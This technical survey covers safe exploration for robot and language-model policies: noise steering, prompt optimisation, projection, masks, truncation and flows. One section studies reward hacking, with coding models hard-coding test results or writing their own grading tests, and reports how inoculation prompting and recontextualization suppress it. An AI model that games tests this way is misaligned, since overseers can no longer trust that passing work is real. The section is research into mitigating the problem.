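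With 15 pedestrians, the success rate dipped slightly early in training. In the other three scenarios, it stayed close to or above the base policy's. It fell much further with residual reinforcement learning, which adds a learned correction to the base policy's action, and with DPPO, which retrains the diffusion policy itself. Policy Decorator, which limits the size of the correction, did better than these two but varied more between seeds.

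DSRL also trained the robot to keep to one side of pedestrians, a rule the base policy did not follow. The base policy must already have been able to pass on either side, since steering cannot add behaviour that the decoder lacks.

The researchers then trained a physical robot for 500 episodes among virtual pedestrians. DSRL's success rate again held mostly steady, while Policy Decorator's fell substantially in one of two scenarios. Policy Decorator still earned a higher return, partly because the return also rewarded following the passing rule.

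This is the most direct evidence that exploring through noise can be less disruptive than exploring over actions, but it is still indirect because the success rate counts both collisions and time-outs as failures. Exploration that maintains the base policy's success rate also fails as often as the base policy, which might be too often around real pedestrians.

### Searching for noise under explicit constraints

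If engineers can write the constraint down, the robot can search for noise that satisfies it. Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026), in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies*, do this afresh at every decision. Their method, INSPO, starts with up to 32 noise vectors, decodes each into an action chunk, and predicts the resulting motion with a model of the robot. It then adjusts the vectors by gradient descent to reduce

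Σ_j max(λ_j c_j, 0) + λ_reg (‖w‖²/d − 1)²

Here c_j is positive if the predicted motion breaks constraint j, and the weights λ set the importance of each term. The last term keeps the length of the noise near √d. INSPO uses the noise vector it changed least among those whose next few actions satisfy every constraint.

Chen and colleagues added obstacles that were absent from the policies' training. In the can task, the robot also had to keep the can upright. The table shows the share of 50 simulated episodes with at least one violation.

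| Method | Pushing a block | Carrying a can | Ten household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 76% | 94% | 92% |
| Best of 32 random samples | 54% | 86% | 94% |
| Correcting the action directly | 28% | 8% | 14% |
| Gradient guidance, best setting | 2% | 6% | 14% |
| INSPO with 32 vectors | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Gradient guidance pushes the action away from the obstacle during each denoising step. It came close to INSPO on the block task but needed 0.89 seconds per decision, compared with 0.03 for INSPO. Picking the best of 32 samples helped little, presumably because the policies rarely avoided the new obstacles by chance. No violations in 50 episodes is a strong result, though compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 6%.

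On a real robot arm, INSPO reduced collisions from 8 in 10 trials to 2 in 10. Chen and colleagues explain that the executed motion can violate the constraints even when the planned one satisfies them, because the controller follows the plan imperfectly. There may also be no noise vector that gives a safe action, in which case the robot needs a separate emergency behaviour.

*Certify, Then Select* (2026), a related method, leaves the noise random. It draws several action chunks from a frozen diffusion policy, checks each against the constraint, and executes the one with the highest estimated value among those that pass. The paper warns that a chunk can pass this check and still lead to a state where the policy has no safe continuation, like the car one metre from the wall, so the method favours chunks after which the policy is still likely to produce safe ones.

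## Varying the prompt instead of the weights

Changing the prompt changes what a language model is likely to produce without changing its weights, much as changing the input noise does for a frozen diffusion policy. Some methods keep the weights fixed and search for a better prompt. Others use prompts to shape the rollouts and then train the weights on those rollouts, sometimes under a different prompt from the one used to generate them.

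### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, improve prompts by trial and error. Their method, whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto, works on systems that call a language model one or more times, each time with a separate prompt. It splits the training examples into a feedback set and a validation set, scores the starting prompts on the validation set, and then repeats four steps:

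1. Choose a version of the system from the pool found so far, and pick one of its prompts to change.
2. Run that version on three feedback examples, and record the model's text, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
3. Show these records to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the new version on the same three examples. If the score improves, add the version to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.

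When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the best average validation score.

GEPA sometimes changes a version of the prompt other than the current best, because a weaker version may solve examples that the best one fails. Suppose version A solves three of four validation examples, B solves only the fourth, and C solves only one that A also solves. GEPA drops C, because A is at least as good on every example, and then picks A with probability 75% and B with probability 25%. On four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 points for always changing the best version.

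Like evolution strategies, GEPA compares scores and doesn't need likelihoods, so it also works on models whose weights are inaccessible. It raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini across six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2.

### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, which trains the weights, on the open model Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for every task.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
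|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (obeying rules about the form of an answer) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

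GEPA leads GRPO by about 6 points on average, but most of that lead comes from the two document-search tasks. Over the other four, its average lead is 0.7 points. On both search tasks, GEPA receives written feedback listing the relevant documents that the system has not yet found, while GRPO receives only a score. The comparison therefore tests the effect of more detailed feedback as much as the effect of changing prompts instead of weights.

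GRPO may also have done worse than it could. After 24,000 rollouts, it had gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench. According to the paper, gradients accumulated for 20 steps before each update. If these are the same steps as the 500 in each run, the weights changed only 25 times. However, the researchers tried several settings by hand, and they also found a similar gap on a version of HoVer when GRPO trained all the weights instead of a small adapter.

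The abstract's claim of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. The search continued to 3,593 because there was no way to tell at that point whether a better prompt would turn up. Counting all rollouts in each search, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer than GRPO. This understates GEPA's advantage, because most of its rollouts were validation runs, whereas GRPO's 24,000 count only training rollouts, from 500 steps of 48 answers each. Counting only training examples, GEPA needed between 79 and 737 rollouts to reach its best prompts.

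The ICLR 2026 abstract of *GEPA* gives the 6% average lead across four tasks, but the revised paper gives it across six. The table supports six, since the lead across the four tasks other than mathematics is about 10 points.

### Sampling under one prompt and training under another

Prompts can also control what a model learns when its weights do change. Suppose a coding model passes a faulty test without solving the problem. This is reward hacking, and ordinary training reinforces it. In inoculation prompting, the training prompts include an instruction to use the hack, which is removed before the model is deployed. The hope is that the model learns to hack only when instructed to.

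Azarbal and colleagues developed a related method called recontextualization. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) describes it as generating answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then training the model on those answers paired with a prompt that allows misbehaviour. Azarbal and colleagues report that this mitigates specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task but not its purpose, without changing the specification.

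| Method | Where the answers come from | Prompt during the weight update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | The model, under the normal prompt | The normal prompt |
| Inoculation, supervised | An existing dataset | One that requests the unwanted behaviour |
| Inoculation, reinforcement learning | The model, usually under the requesting prompt | One that requests the unwanted behaviour |
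| Recontextualization | The model, under a discouraging prompt | One that permits the unwanted behaviour |

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the weights less. This fits the softmax formula, in which training on a token with probability p raises its logit in proportion to 1 − p. If a hack has a probability of 5% under the normal prompt and 90% under one that asks for it, the increase is proportional to 0.95 under the normal prompt and 0.10 under the other.

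### What happened to the unwanted behaviour

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the supervised version in four settings. In one, they trained Qwen 2 7B on coding answers that all hard-coded the result of a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model still wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. It presumably learned Python syntax and how to follow the format from these examples.

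Tan and colleagues showed that the effect can be selective. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without the instruction, the model answered in English, often in capitals. They also studied datasets of narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, that make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Training with an instruction that described a malicious assistant greatly reduced this spread on three such datasets. The models still showed the narrow behaviour, so they would still have broken a rule against insecure code.

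The prompt's wording matters a great deal. When Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from agreeing with wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training generally suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Designers therefore need to know in advance which behaviour to ask for. Africa and Holmes cite later work that attributes part of the effect to having any fixed prompt during training, but unrelated instructions did much worse than relevant ones in Wichers and colleagues' coding tests.

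In reinforcement learning, the results conflict. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models hacked nearly 100% of the time under the inoculation prompt and almost never after it was removed. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had much less success with Qwen3-4B on programming problems whose grader accepted a test function written by the model.

| Training method | Hacking, no system prompt | Hacking, prompt forbids it | Accuracy, no system prompt |
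|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 41.8 ± 6.2% | 53.6 ± 8.7% | 43.3% |
| GRPO with inoculation | 23.3 ± 17.4% | 39.1 ± 14.8% | 40.0% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 0% | 0% | 42.0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty under the default prompt | 0% | 0% | 45.1% |

The two experiments used different models, tasks and prompts, so it is unclear why their results conflict. The wide spread in Zhao and colleagues' results suggests that inoculation worked in some runs and failed in others. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic has used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

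The last row of the table is Zhao and colleagues' own method. It trains the model under one prompt while penalising any drift from the original model under another, the default with no system message:

loss = L_RL(training prompt) + 0.05 · D_KL(new model ‖ original model, default prompt)

This restricted the model's learning less than a penalty under the training prompt did, though accuracy differed by only a few points. It also almost eliminated hacking under the training prompt (0.2%), which the penalty does not directly require. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model sampled hacks less often and so had fewer chances to learn from them.

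### The likelihood under two prompts

To sample each token, the model computes its exact probability given the prompt. If the prompt changes between sampling and training, the data becomes off-policy even though the weights are the same. The importance ratio is then the token's probability under the training prompt divided by its probability under the sampling prompt.

Suppose the model chooses between two tokens at some point in an answer. One begins a shortcut that always earns a reward of 1, and the other begins an honest attempt that succeeds half the time. Prompt A discourages shortcuts and prompt B permits them. The model samples answers under A and trains on them under B.

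| | Shortcut | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under A | 10% | 90% |
| Probability under B | 60% | 40% |
| Ratio using both prompts | 6 | 0.44 |
| Ratio using B twice | 1 | 1 |

The expected reward under prompt B is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, but the samples from prompt A average only 0.55. Weighting each sample by its probability under B divided by its probability under A gives 0.1 × 6 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.44 × 0.5, which is also 0.8. A program that computes both probabilities under B gets a ratio of 1 before the first update, so the average stays at 0.55.

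The correction also changes what the model learns. With advantages measured from the sample average of 0.55, the mean push on the shortcut's logit is 0.045 without the correction and 0.12 with it. The second figure is exactly what sampling under B would have given on average, so a full correction cancels the benefit of sampling under a prompt that discourages shortcuts. Without the correction, the update doesn't follow the gradient of expected reward under either prompt, but the model learns from fewer shortcuts. In recontextualization, the mismatch between the prompts may be the purpose of the method, so a designer should not correct for it automatically.

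Where a designer does want the correction, it is better kept apart from PPO's limit on the ratio. The full ratio splits into two factors:

π_new(token|B) / π_old(token|A) = [π_new(token|B) / π_old(token|B)] × [π_old(token|B) / π_old(token|A)]

The first factor starts at 1 and measures the change in the weights, which PPO is designed to limit. The second measures the change of prompt. If the algorithm applied a typical upper limit of 1.2 to the product, the rewarded shortcut, with its ratio of 6, would contribute no gradient. Bai and colleagues separate the two factors in the same way for weight noise and cap the second. A cap of 10 would not affect this example, but if prompt A cut the shortcut's probability to 0.1%, the ratio would be 600 and the cap would remove most of the correction.

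### Is a prompt a kind of token noise?

Bai and colleagues class both prompt changes and temperature as noise in the action space, and object that such noise is mostly unrelated from one token to the next. That describes temperature well, but not a prompt that stays fixed for a whole rollout, because every token then depends on the same altered input and the same preceding text always leads to the same probabilities. Weight noise held fixed for a rollout has the same property.

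Suppose an answer in the two-prompt example contains two such choices, independent once the prompt is known, and a coin toss selects prompt A or B. If one toss sets the prompt for the whole answer, the probability of two shortcuts is the average of 0.1² and 0.6², or 18.5%. If the coin is tossed again before each token, the probability is 0.35², or 12.3%. Keeping the prompt fixed produces more answers that are consistent throughout, as fixed weight noise does.

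The marginal likelihood of an answer is also easier to compute with a short list of prompts than with weight noise. It is an exact sum with one term per prompt, whereas weight noise requires an integral over billions of weights. The sum must average the likelihoods of whole answers (18.5% here), not multiply the averages for single tokens. GEPA has no short list to sum over, because a language model writes its prompts and can write almost any prompt.

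### What a prompt can bound

A prompt changes how likely a model's behaviours are but doesn't rule any of them out. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with plain GRPO hacked 53.6% of the time under a prompt that forbade hacking, no less often than without the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model to accept harmful requests. Instructing it to refuse them lowered its acceptance rate from 100% to 26.2%, but the model had accepted none before this training.

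If the weights stay fixed, removing the new prompt restores the original model exactly. But the limits the model learned in training may not fully hold while the new prompt is in use. On IFBench, a variant of GEPA that merges prompts from different versions scored 28.2, compared with 36.9 for the original prompts. It had chosen its prompts using one set of answer-format rules, and the test used new ones.

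Tan and colleagues found that several system prompts still brought out broad misbehaviour in inoculated models. One of these prompts only described writing insecure code and had not been used in training. The training had suppressed the misbehaviour by default without removing it.

GEPA also does not treat a constraint as a limit during its search. In PUPA, the score combines the quality of the answer with the amount of private information that reaches an untrusted outside model, so better answers can make up for more leakage. GEPA first tests each rewritten prompt on three examples, so a poor one usually does little damage. But by the time the score records a leak, the outside model already has the data. A program that checked each request before sending it could block the leaks it recognised, whatever the prompt.

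## Projecting actions or truncating the policy

In robot control, actions are numbers, so a program that checks them can replace a forbidden action with an allowed one instead of only blocking it, provided the feasible action set in the current state is known. Projection moves a forbidden action to the nearest feasible one. A ray mask shrinks every action towards a safe point until all of them lie in the feasible set. Truncation removes the forbidden part of the policy's distribution and rescales the rest, so the policy never draws a forbidden action.

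If the feasible set is correct, all three methods exclude infeasible actions from the first episode, whatever the policy's weights. They differ in how well the policy learns and how they affect its likelihood.

### Where the feasible set comes from

Some feasible sets come directly from hardware limits, such as those on torque or power. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call these specified sets. Derived sets come from limits on the robot's state and are harder to compute. Engineers usually use reachability analysis, which takes a model with bounded disturbances and finds every state the robot could be in after the next step. An action is feasible if all of those states lie in a region that the robot can always stay inside.

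In the earlier one-variable system, x⁺ = 1.2x + u + d, suppose that x must stay between −5 and 5, the motor command u must stay between −2 and 2, and the disturbance d is at most 0.1 in size. At x = 4, the feasible commands run from −2 to 0.1. But if x actually grows by 30% per step instead of 20%, a command of 0.1 can take it to 5.3 even without a disturbance. The check would still approve that command, because the feasible set was computed with the wrong growth rate.

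### What each method does to an action

In the earlier example, the policy draws two motor commands from a Gaussian with mean (0.4, 0.4) and standard deviation 0.3, and the constraint is a1 + a2 ≤ 1. When their sum exceeds 1, projection subtracts half the excess from each command, so (0.7, 0.7) becomes (0.5, 0.5).

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, introduced the ray mask:

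a′ = c + (λ_F / λ_A)(a − c)

Here c is a point inside the feasible set, λ_F is the distance from c to the edge of that set in the direction of a, and λ_A is the distance in the same direction to the edge of the motors' full range. Suppose each motor accepts values from 0 to 1, c is (0.3, 0.3), and the feasible set ends at (0.5, 0.5) along the diagonal. The full range ends at (1, 1), so λ_F/λ_A is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

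The linear mask also moves actions that were already safe. Walter and colleagues therefore proposed a hyperbolic version, which follows a tanh curve and changes safe actions less.

| Method | (0.4, 0.4) becomes | (0.7, 0.7) becomes | (0.9, 0.9) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | (0.400, 0.400) | (0.500, 0.500) | (0.500, 0.500) |
| Linear ray mask | (0.329, 0.329) | (0.414, 0.414) | (0.471, 0.471) |
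| Hyperbolic ray mask | (0.393, 0.393) | (0.493, 0.493) | (0.499, 0.499) |
| Truncation | (0.400, 0.400) | Never drawn | Never drawn |

### What happens to the likelihood

In the example, 32% of the Gaussian's draws break the limit, and projection puts all of them on the line a1 + a2 = 1. A line has no area, so the projected policy has no ordinary density there. With a single straight edge, one can still write a separate density along the line. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) states that, in general, the projected policy has no closed-form density.

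The ray mask is one-to-one, so its output has a density. With n motors, this is the density of the original action divided by (λ_F/λ_A)ⁿ. At (0.7, 0.7), the divisor is 0.08, so the density is about 12 times higher. The factor does not depend on the policy's weights, so it drops out of the policy gradient and cancels in importance ratios. PPO can therefore use the Gaussian likelihood of the original action. SAC needs the factor because its bonus for randomness depends on the density of the final action. The mask also assumes that the original action lies within the motors' range. A Gaussian can exceed that range, and clipping its output would again pile up probability at the edge.

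Truncation divides the density inside the set by the probability Z that the original policy gives to the set:

π_trunc(a|s) = π(a|s) / Z

Here Z is 0.68, so truncation adds 0.38 to the log-density of every feasible action. The density of (0.6, 0.3), for example, rises from 1.34 to 1.97. Unlike the ray mask's factor, Z changes with the policy's weights, so it also enters the gradient:

∇ log π_trunc = ∇ log π − ∇ log Z

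For the action (0.6, 0.3), the gradient of the first term with respect to the mean is (2.2, −1.1). Subtracting ∇ log Z adds 1.2 to each coordinate, so the correct gradient is about (3.5, 0.1). If the action turned out well, an update that ignored Z would lower the second coordinate of the mean when it should rise slightly. It should rise because the truncated policy's average action is (0.29, 0.29), which puts the action's second coordinate of 0.3 just above average.

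Importance ratios change too. When the mean moved from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.4) in the earlier example, the ratio for this action was 1.18. Accounting for Z, which falls from 0.68 to 0.59 in the same move, raises the ratio to 1.36. Only the second value exceeds PPO's typical upper limit of 1.2, so PPO would treat the two differently.

### How projection erases the gradient

Projection maps the actions (0.8, 0.4), (0.9, 0.5) and (1.0, 0.6) all to (0.7, 0.3). They get the same reward, so the policy can't learn from the reward which of them is closest to the feasible set.

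The effect is easiest to see in algorithms such as DDPG and TD3, which pass the gradient of a value estimate back through the action. If the projection is part of the policy, this gradient is multiplied by the projection's matrix of derivatives, its Jacobian. In the example the Jacobian is

[ 0.5, −0.5 ; −0.5, 0.5 ]

If both commands should be lower, the gradient is (−1, −1), the product is (0, 0), and the policy learns nothing. A gradient of (1, 0) becomes (0.5, −0.5), which moves the action along the edge of the set. Projection removes only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the edge, which is the whole gradient when there is a single motor.

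A ray mask preserves some gradient in every direction. At (0.7, 0.7), the linear mask passes on 29% of the gradient along the ray and the hyperbolic mask 7%, which falls to 1% at (0.9, 0.9). The hyperbolic mask leaves safe actions almost unchanged, but its gradient is weak far outside the safe set.

### Projection in the policy or in the environment

Alternatively, an engineer can treat the projection as part of the environment, as DSRL does with its decoder, and train on the unprojected action and its Gaussian likelihood. But all actions that project to the same point then have the same value, so the correct value estimate is flat along the direction of projection outside the set.

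In an early benchmark, *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) compared methods on simulated robots using TD3 and SAC. The simple approach of treating the projection as part of the environment did about as well as specialised algorithms. Passing gradients through the projection did no better and could take much longer to run. Two radial maps were competitive and needed less computation than the existing algorithms. One pulls only forbidden actions back along the ray, while the other resembles the hyperbolic mask.

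Markgraf and colleagues later explained part of this result. They proved that the best achievable return is the same wherever the projection is placed. For algorithms like A2C, which learn a stochastic policy and estimate only the value of states, the updates are also identical. The unbiased gradient for a projected policy uses the likelihood of the original action, so these algorithms do not require the missing density.

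The choice does matter for TD3. The table shows average returns over seven training runs, each tested with ten random seeds. The variants in the last three columns add a penalty for the distance between the original and the projected action. "Distance loss" applies this penalty only to the current step, while "penalty critic" also estimates future penalties.

| Task | In the environment | In the policy | Environment, penalised reward | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
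|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Avoiding obstacles | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Home energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without penalties, projection in the environment did clearly better than projection in the policy on three of the four tasks. An imperfect value estimate is not perfectly flat, which may help, whereas the projection's Jacobian always removes the gradient. Penalties helped the policy version on every task but the environment version on only two. The penalised columns show the best of four penalty weights, which inflates those results somewhat. Computing derivatives through the projection also made training about 4 to 12 times slower.

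A stochastic policy can also get stuck if nearly every action it samples projects to the same action, because there is then no difference in reward to learn from. On the pendulum, A2C had a return of −177 without a penalty, and adding the distance loss raised it to −7.

Penalties also affect how much a policy relies on the projection. On the quadrotor, TD3 with the projection in the environment needed about 194 corrections per episode, and the strongest reward penalty reduced this to 46. A policy that needs correcting so often would be unsafe without the projection, even though it never broke a constraint in training.

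### Masks instead of projection

*Excluding the Irrelevant* tested the ray mask and an early form of truncation with PPO. It also tested a generator mask, for feasible sets that are the image of a cube under a linear map (zonotopes). The policy chooses a point z in the cube, and the action is a = c + Gz for a matrix G. If z is Gaussian and none of its coordinates need clipping, the action is also Gaussian and has a simple likelihood.

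The comparison included unrestricted PPO and a method that replaces each forbidden action with a random feasible one. The table shows each method's average returns over ten trained models. In Seeker, a point robot must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. In Walker2D, a two-legged robot has a limit on the total power of its six motors.

| Task | Share of action space that is feasible | Unrestricted PPO | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask | Truncation |
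|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 70% | −71 | −60 | −20 | 19 | −14 |
| 2D quadrotor | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| 3D quadrotor | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walker2D | 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | Not run |

Restricting exploration made PPO more sample-efficient, especially on Seeker and the 3D quadrotor. But on the quadrotors, random replacement did about as well as the masks, so most of the benefit there came from the feasible set itself.

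The Walker2D baseline needs careful interpretation because every episode ended as soon as the robot exceeded the power limit. Without this termination rule, unrestricted PPO scored 2,178, slightly above the ray mask, but only 0.05% of its actions stayed within the limit. The generator mask may have scored lower because its search space was larger, with the policy choosing 36 numbers to control six motors.

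The problems with this version of truncation were that it ignored ∇ log Z and drew each action by a long random walk through the feasible set. Training with it on Walker2D would have taken about 60 hours, compared with 21 minutes for unrestricted PPO, so the researchers left it out.

### Repairing the gradient

Walter and colleagues tested repairs in a setting where gradients matter even more. They used differentiable simulators, so the learning algorithm, SHAC, could compute gradients of the reward through the physics, the safeguard and the policy.

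On the quadrotor, SHAC had an average return of −157 without a safeguard, −251 with a linear ray mask and −333 with projection. On the pendulum, which has only one motor, two of ten runs got stuck with projection and none did with the ray mask. Adding a distance loss to projection raised returns to the level of training without a safeguard, although one pendulum run still got stuck. The hyperbolic mask with the same loss did best on the quadrotor, and all of its runs converged on all three tasks.

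Another repair skips the Jacobian and passes the gradient back unchanged. This closed the gap on the quadrotor, where the best action is usually safe. But if the best action is forbidden, the policy settles on the point where the ray towards that action leaves the feasible set, and a better feasible action may lie elsewhere. With this repair, five of the 30 runs across the three tasks got stuck.

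Neither safeguard was best with every algorithm. On a home energy task, PPO had an average return of about −2,300 with projection and −339,000 with the ray mask. SAC did better with the ray mask, averaging −1,800 compared with −150,000 with projection. These averages exclude runs that got stuck, including three for PPO with projection. In the pendulum task, projection made training 4 to 5 times slower, and the ray mask made it 7 to 10 times slower. Most of the ray mask's extra time went into finding a centre for a derived feasible set, so it would be faster with a specified set.

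### Estimating the normalizing constant

In *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, Stolz and colleagues address both problems of the 2024 version. The first is the normalizing constant,

Z = ∫ π(a|s) da, taken over the feasible set

With one straight limit, Z is easy to compute because only the distribution of a1 + a2 matters. It is also easy for a box, where each coordinate has its own lower and upper limit. If the coordinates are independent, Z is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. With several slanted limits, there is generally no formula for Z. Random sampling needs many draws for an accurate estimate, and the computation needed for systematic numerical integration grows exponentially with the number of motors. Neither method easily gives the gradient of Z.

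Stolz and colleagues therefore replace the feasible set with boxes when they compute likelihoods. The inner box is the largest that fits inside the set, and the outer box is the smallest that contains it. The true Z must lie between their two values. A weighted average gives a third estimate for n motors:

Z_combined = (1 − 1/2ⁿ) Z_inner + (1/2ⁿ) Z_outer

In the two-motor example, suppose again that each command must also lie between 0 and 1. The feasible set is then a triangle, the inner box runs from 0 to 0.5 in each coordinate, and the outer box from 0 to 1.

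| | Z | Added to the log-density |
|---|---|---|
| Inner box | 0.29 | 1.23 |
| Outer box | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Combined | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| True value | 0.51 | 0.68 |

These errors do not affect safety, because the policy still draws its actions from the exact set. They only bias the updates.

Truncation can also handle a feasible set made of several separate pieces. Suppose a robot may steer left or right round a pillar but not straight ahead. A ray mask then has no single safe centre to shrink actions towards. Projection moves a steering action of 0.01 to the right-hand edge and one of −0.01 to the left-hand edge, so a tiny change in the policy can switch the robot from one side to the other. Truncation removes the unsafe middle from the policy's distribution. Stolz and colleagues propose covering such sets with many boxes and adding up their probabilities, but they did not test this extension.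 Their formula for the randomness (entropy) of the resulting policy is wrong as printed because it should weight each box's entropy by its share of the probability.

### Drawing actions from the truncated policy

The second problem is how to draw actions quickly. Rejection sampling draws from the original Gaussian until an action falls inside the set. With Z = 0.68 this takes 1.5 draws on average, but with Z = 0.001 it takes 1,000, and the number of draws has no upper limit.

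Stolz and colleagues stop after 100 rejections and switch to a random walk. If 1% of the probability lies inside the set, all 100 samples are rejected 37% of the time. The walk starts from a point inside the set and repeats the same step many times: it picks a random direction, finds where that line leaves the set, and draws the next point from the Gaussian along the segment inside the set. The walk never leaves the set, so even a short one returns a feasible action, although its distribution is then only approximately right. The method requires a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

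SAC also requires the gradient of a sampled action with respect to the policy's mean. The paper writes the action as the mean plus scaled noise and differentiates that expression with the noise held fixed. This gradient is biased because the range of allowed noise shifts with the mean. In the example with the single limit a1 + a2 ≤ 1, raising both coordinates of the mean by 0.1 raises the truncated policy's average action by only 0.04 in each, but the formula treats every action as rising by the full 0.1. If the constraints form a box, sampling each coordinate by inverting its cumulative distribution gives an exact gradient.

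### What the tests found

To check the estimates of Z, Stolz and colleagues generated 1,000 random Gaussians and feasible sets for each number of dimensions from 2 to 6. The paper gives the total as 6,000, but these counts add up to 5,000. The combined estimate had the lowest median error in every dimension, and the outer box had the highest in three or more dimensions. In a separate timing test, pure rejection sampling was occasionally very slow, and the random walk was slow throughout. Combining the two methods removed the extreme delays.

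The learning tests used 2D and 3D versions of Seeker with several obstacles, and the 2D quadrotor. Each method had ten runs with PPO and ten with SAC. PPO trained for about 300,000 steps on the 2D tasks and 800,000 on 3D Seeker, and SAC trained for roughly a third as many. In Seeker, the agent gained 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 100 for a collision. The paper reports returns as learning curves, which give the following ranking.

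| Task | Best results | Results when the likelihood ignored truncation |
|---|---|---|
| 2D Seeker, PPO and SAC | Outer box | Struggled to learn |
| 3D Seeker, PPO and SAC | Outer box | Failed to learn |
| Quadrotor, PPO | Box-shaped feasible set with exact likelihood | Box-shaped set failed after early progress; full set slightly beat all three estimates |
| Quadrotor, SAC | Box-shaped set with exact likelihood, and inner box | Box-shaped set did not learn; full set stopped improving early |

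Correcting the likelihood therefore helped in every case except PPO on the quadrotor with the full set. The comparison on box-shaped sets is especially clear, because the only difference there was whether the likelihood was correct.

However, accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because the outer box gave the worst estimates of Z in the numerical test but the best returns on both Seeker tasks. Stolz and colleagues suggest that very small values of Z make training unstable, and that the outer box helps because it overestimates Z.

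The estimates also take time, because each state requires solving two linear optimisation problems per motor for the outer box and one harder problem for the inner box. The experiments compared versions of truncation only with one another, so they do not show whether a corrected truncated policy learns better than projection with a penalty or a ray mask.

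## Learning an invertible map onto the allowed actions

Truncation needs a normalizing constant that rarely has a formula, and projection leaves the policy without an ordinary density. An invertible map avoids both problems. The policy chooses an input, and the map turns each input into a different allowed action. A normalizing flow is one such map, made of a chain of invertible steps, usually learned, that turn a simple base distribution into a more complicated one. The function h in the two-motor example was a flow with a single step.

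### The density of a mapped action

Suppose a motor command must stay between 0 and 0.5. The policy draws u from a standard Gaussian and executes

a = 0.5 · sigmoid(u), where sigmoid(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

The sigmoid always lies between 0 and 1, so no value of u can break the limit. The change-of-variables formula gives the density of the action:

p(a) = p(u) / |da/du|

At u = 0 the action is 0.25, the slope da/du is 0.125 and the Gaussian density is 0.399. The density of the action is therefore 0.399/0.125 = 3.19. At u = 2 the action is 0.44 and its density is 1.03. A uniform distribution over the allowed range would have a density of 2, so this policy samples actions near the middle of the range more often than uniform sampling would.

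With several motors, the absolute determinant of the matrix of derivatives J replaces the slope. Flows keep this determinant easy to compute by using coupling layers. Each layer splits its input z into two parts, leaves z₁ unchanged and outputs

x₂ = (z₂ − t(z₁, s)) · exp(−k(z₁, s))

where t and k are ordinary neural networks that also see the state s. Since z₁ passes through unchanged, one can recompute t and k from the output and solve for z₂. The log-determinant is just minus the sum of the k values, which is far easier to calculate than the 1,600 by 1,600 determinant for π0.

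### FlowPG

*FlowPG* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2024) fits a flow to examples of allowed actions before reinforcement learning begins. This takes no robot time, but requires a formula for the constraint and a way to sample from the allowed set.

In Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, actions must satisfy a₁² + a₂² ≤ 0.05. Only 3.93% of random actions with components between −1 and 1 do. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead generates samples by simulating a particle that moves freely inside the allowed set and meets an infinitely high wall at the edge. All of its samples were valid, and generating a million took at most five minutes.

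This does not work for a task in which the policy must distribute exactly 150 bikes over five stations that can hold at most 35 each. For that task, the researchers write the number of bikes at each station in binary and compile the rules into a logical circuit called a probabilistic sentential decision diagram. The circuit represents exactly the 23,751 valid allocations and can draw each with equal probability.

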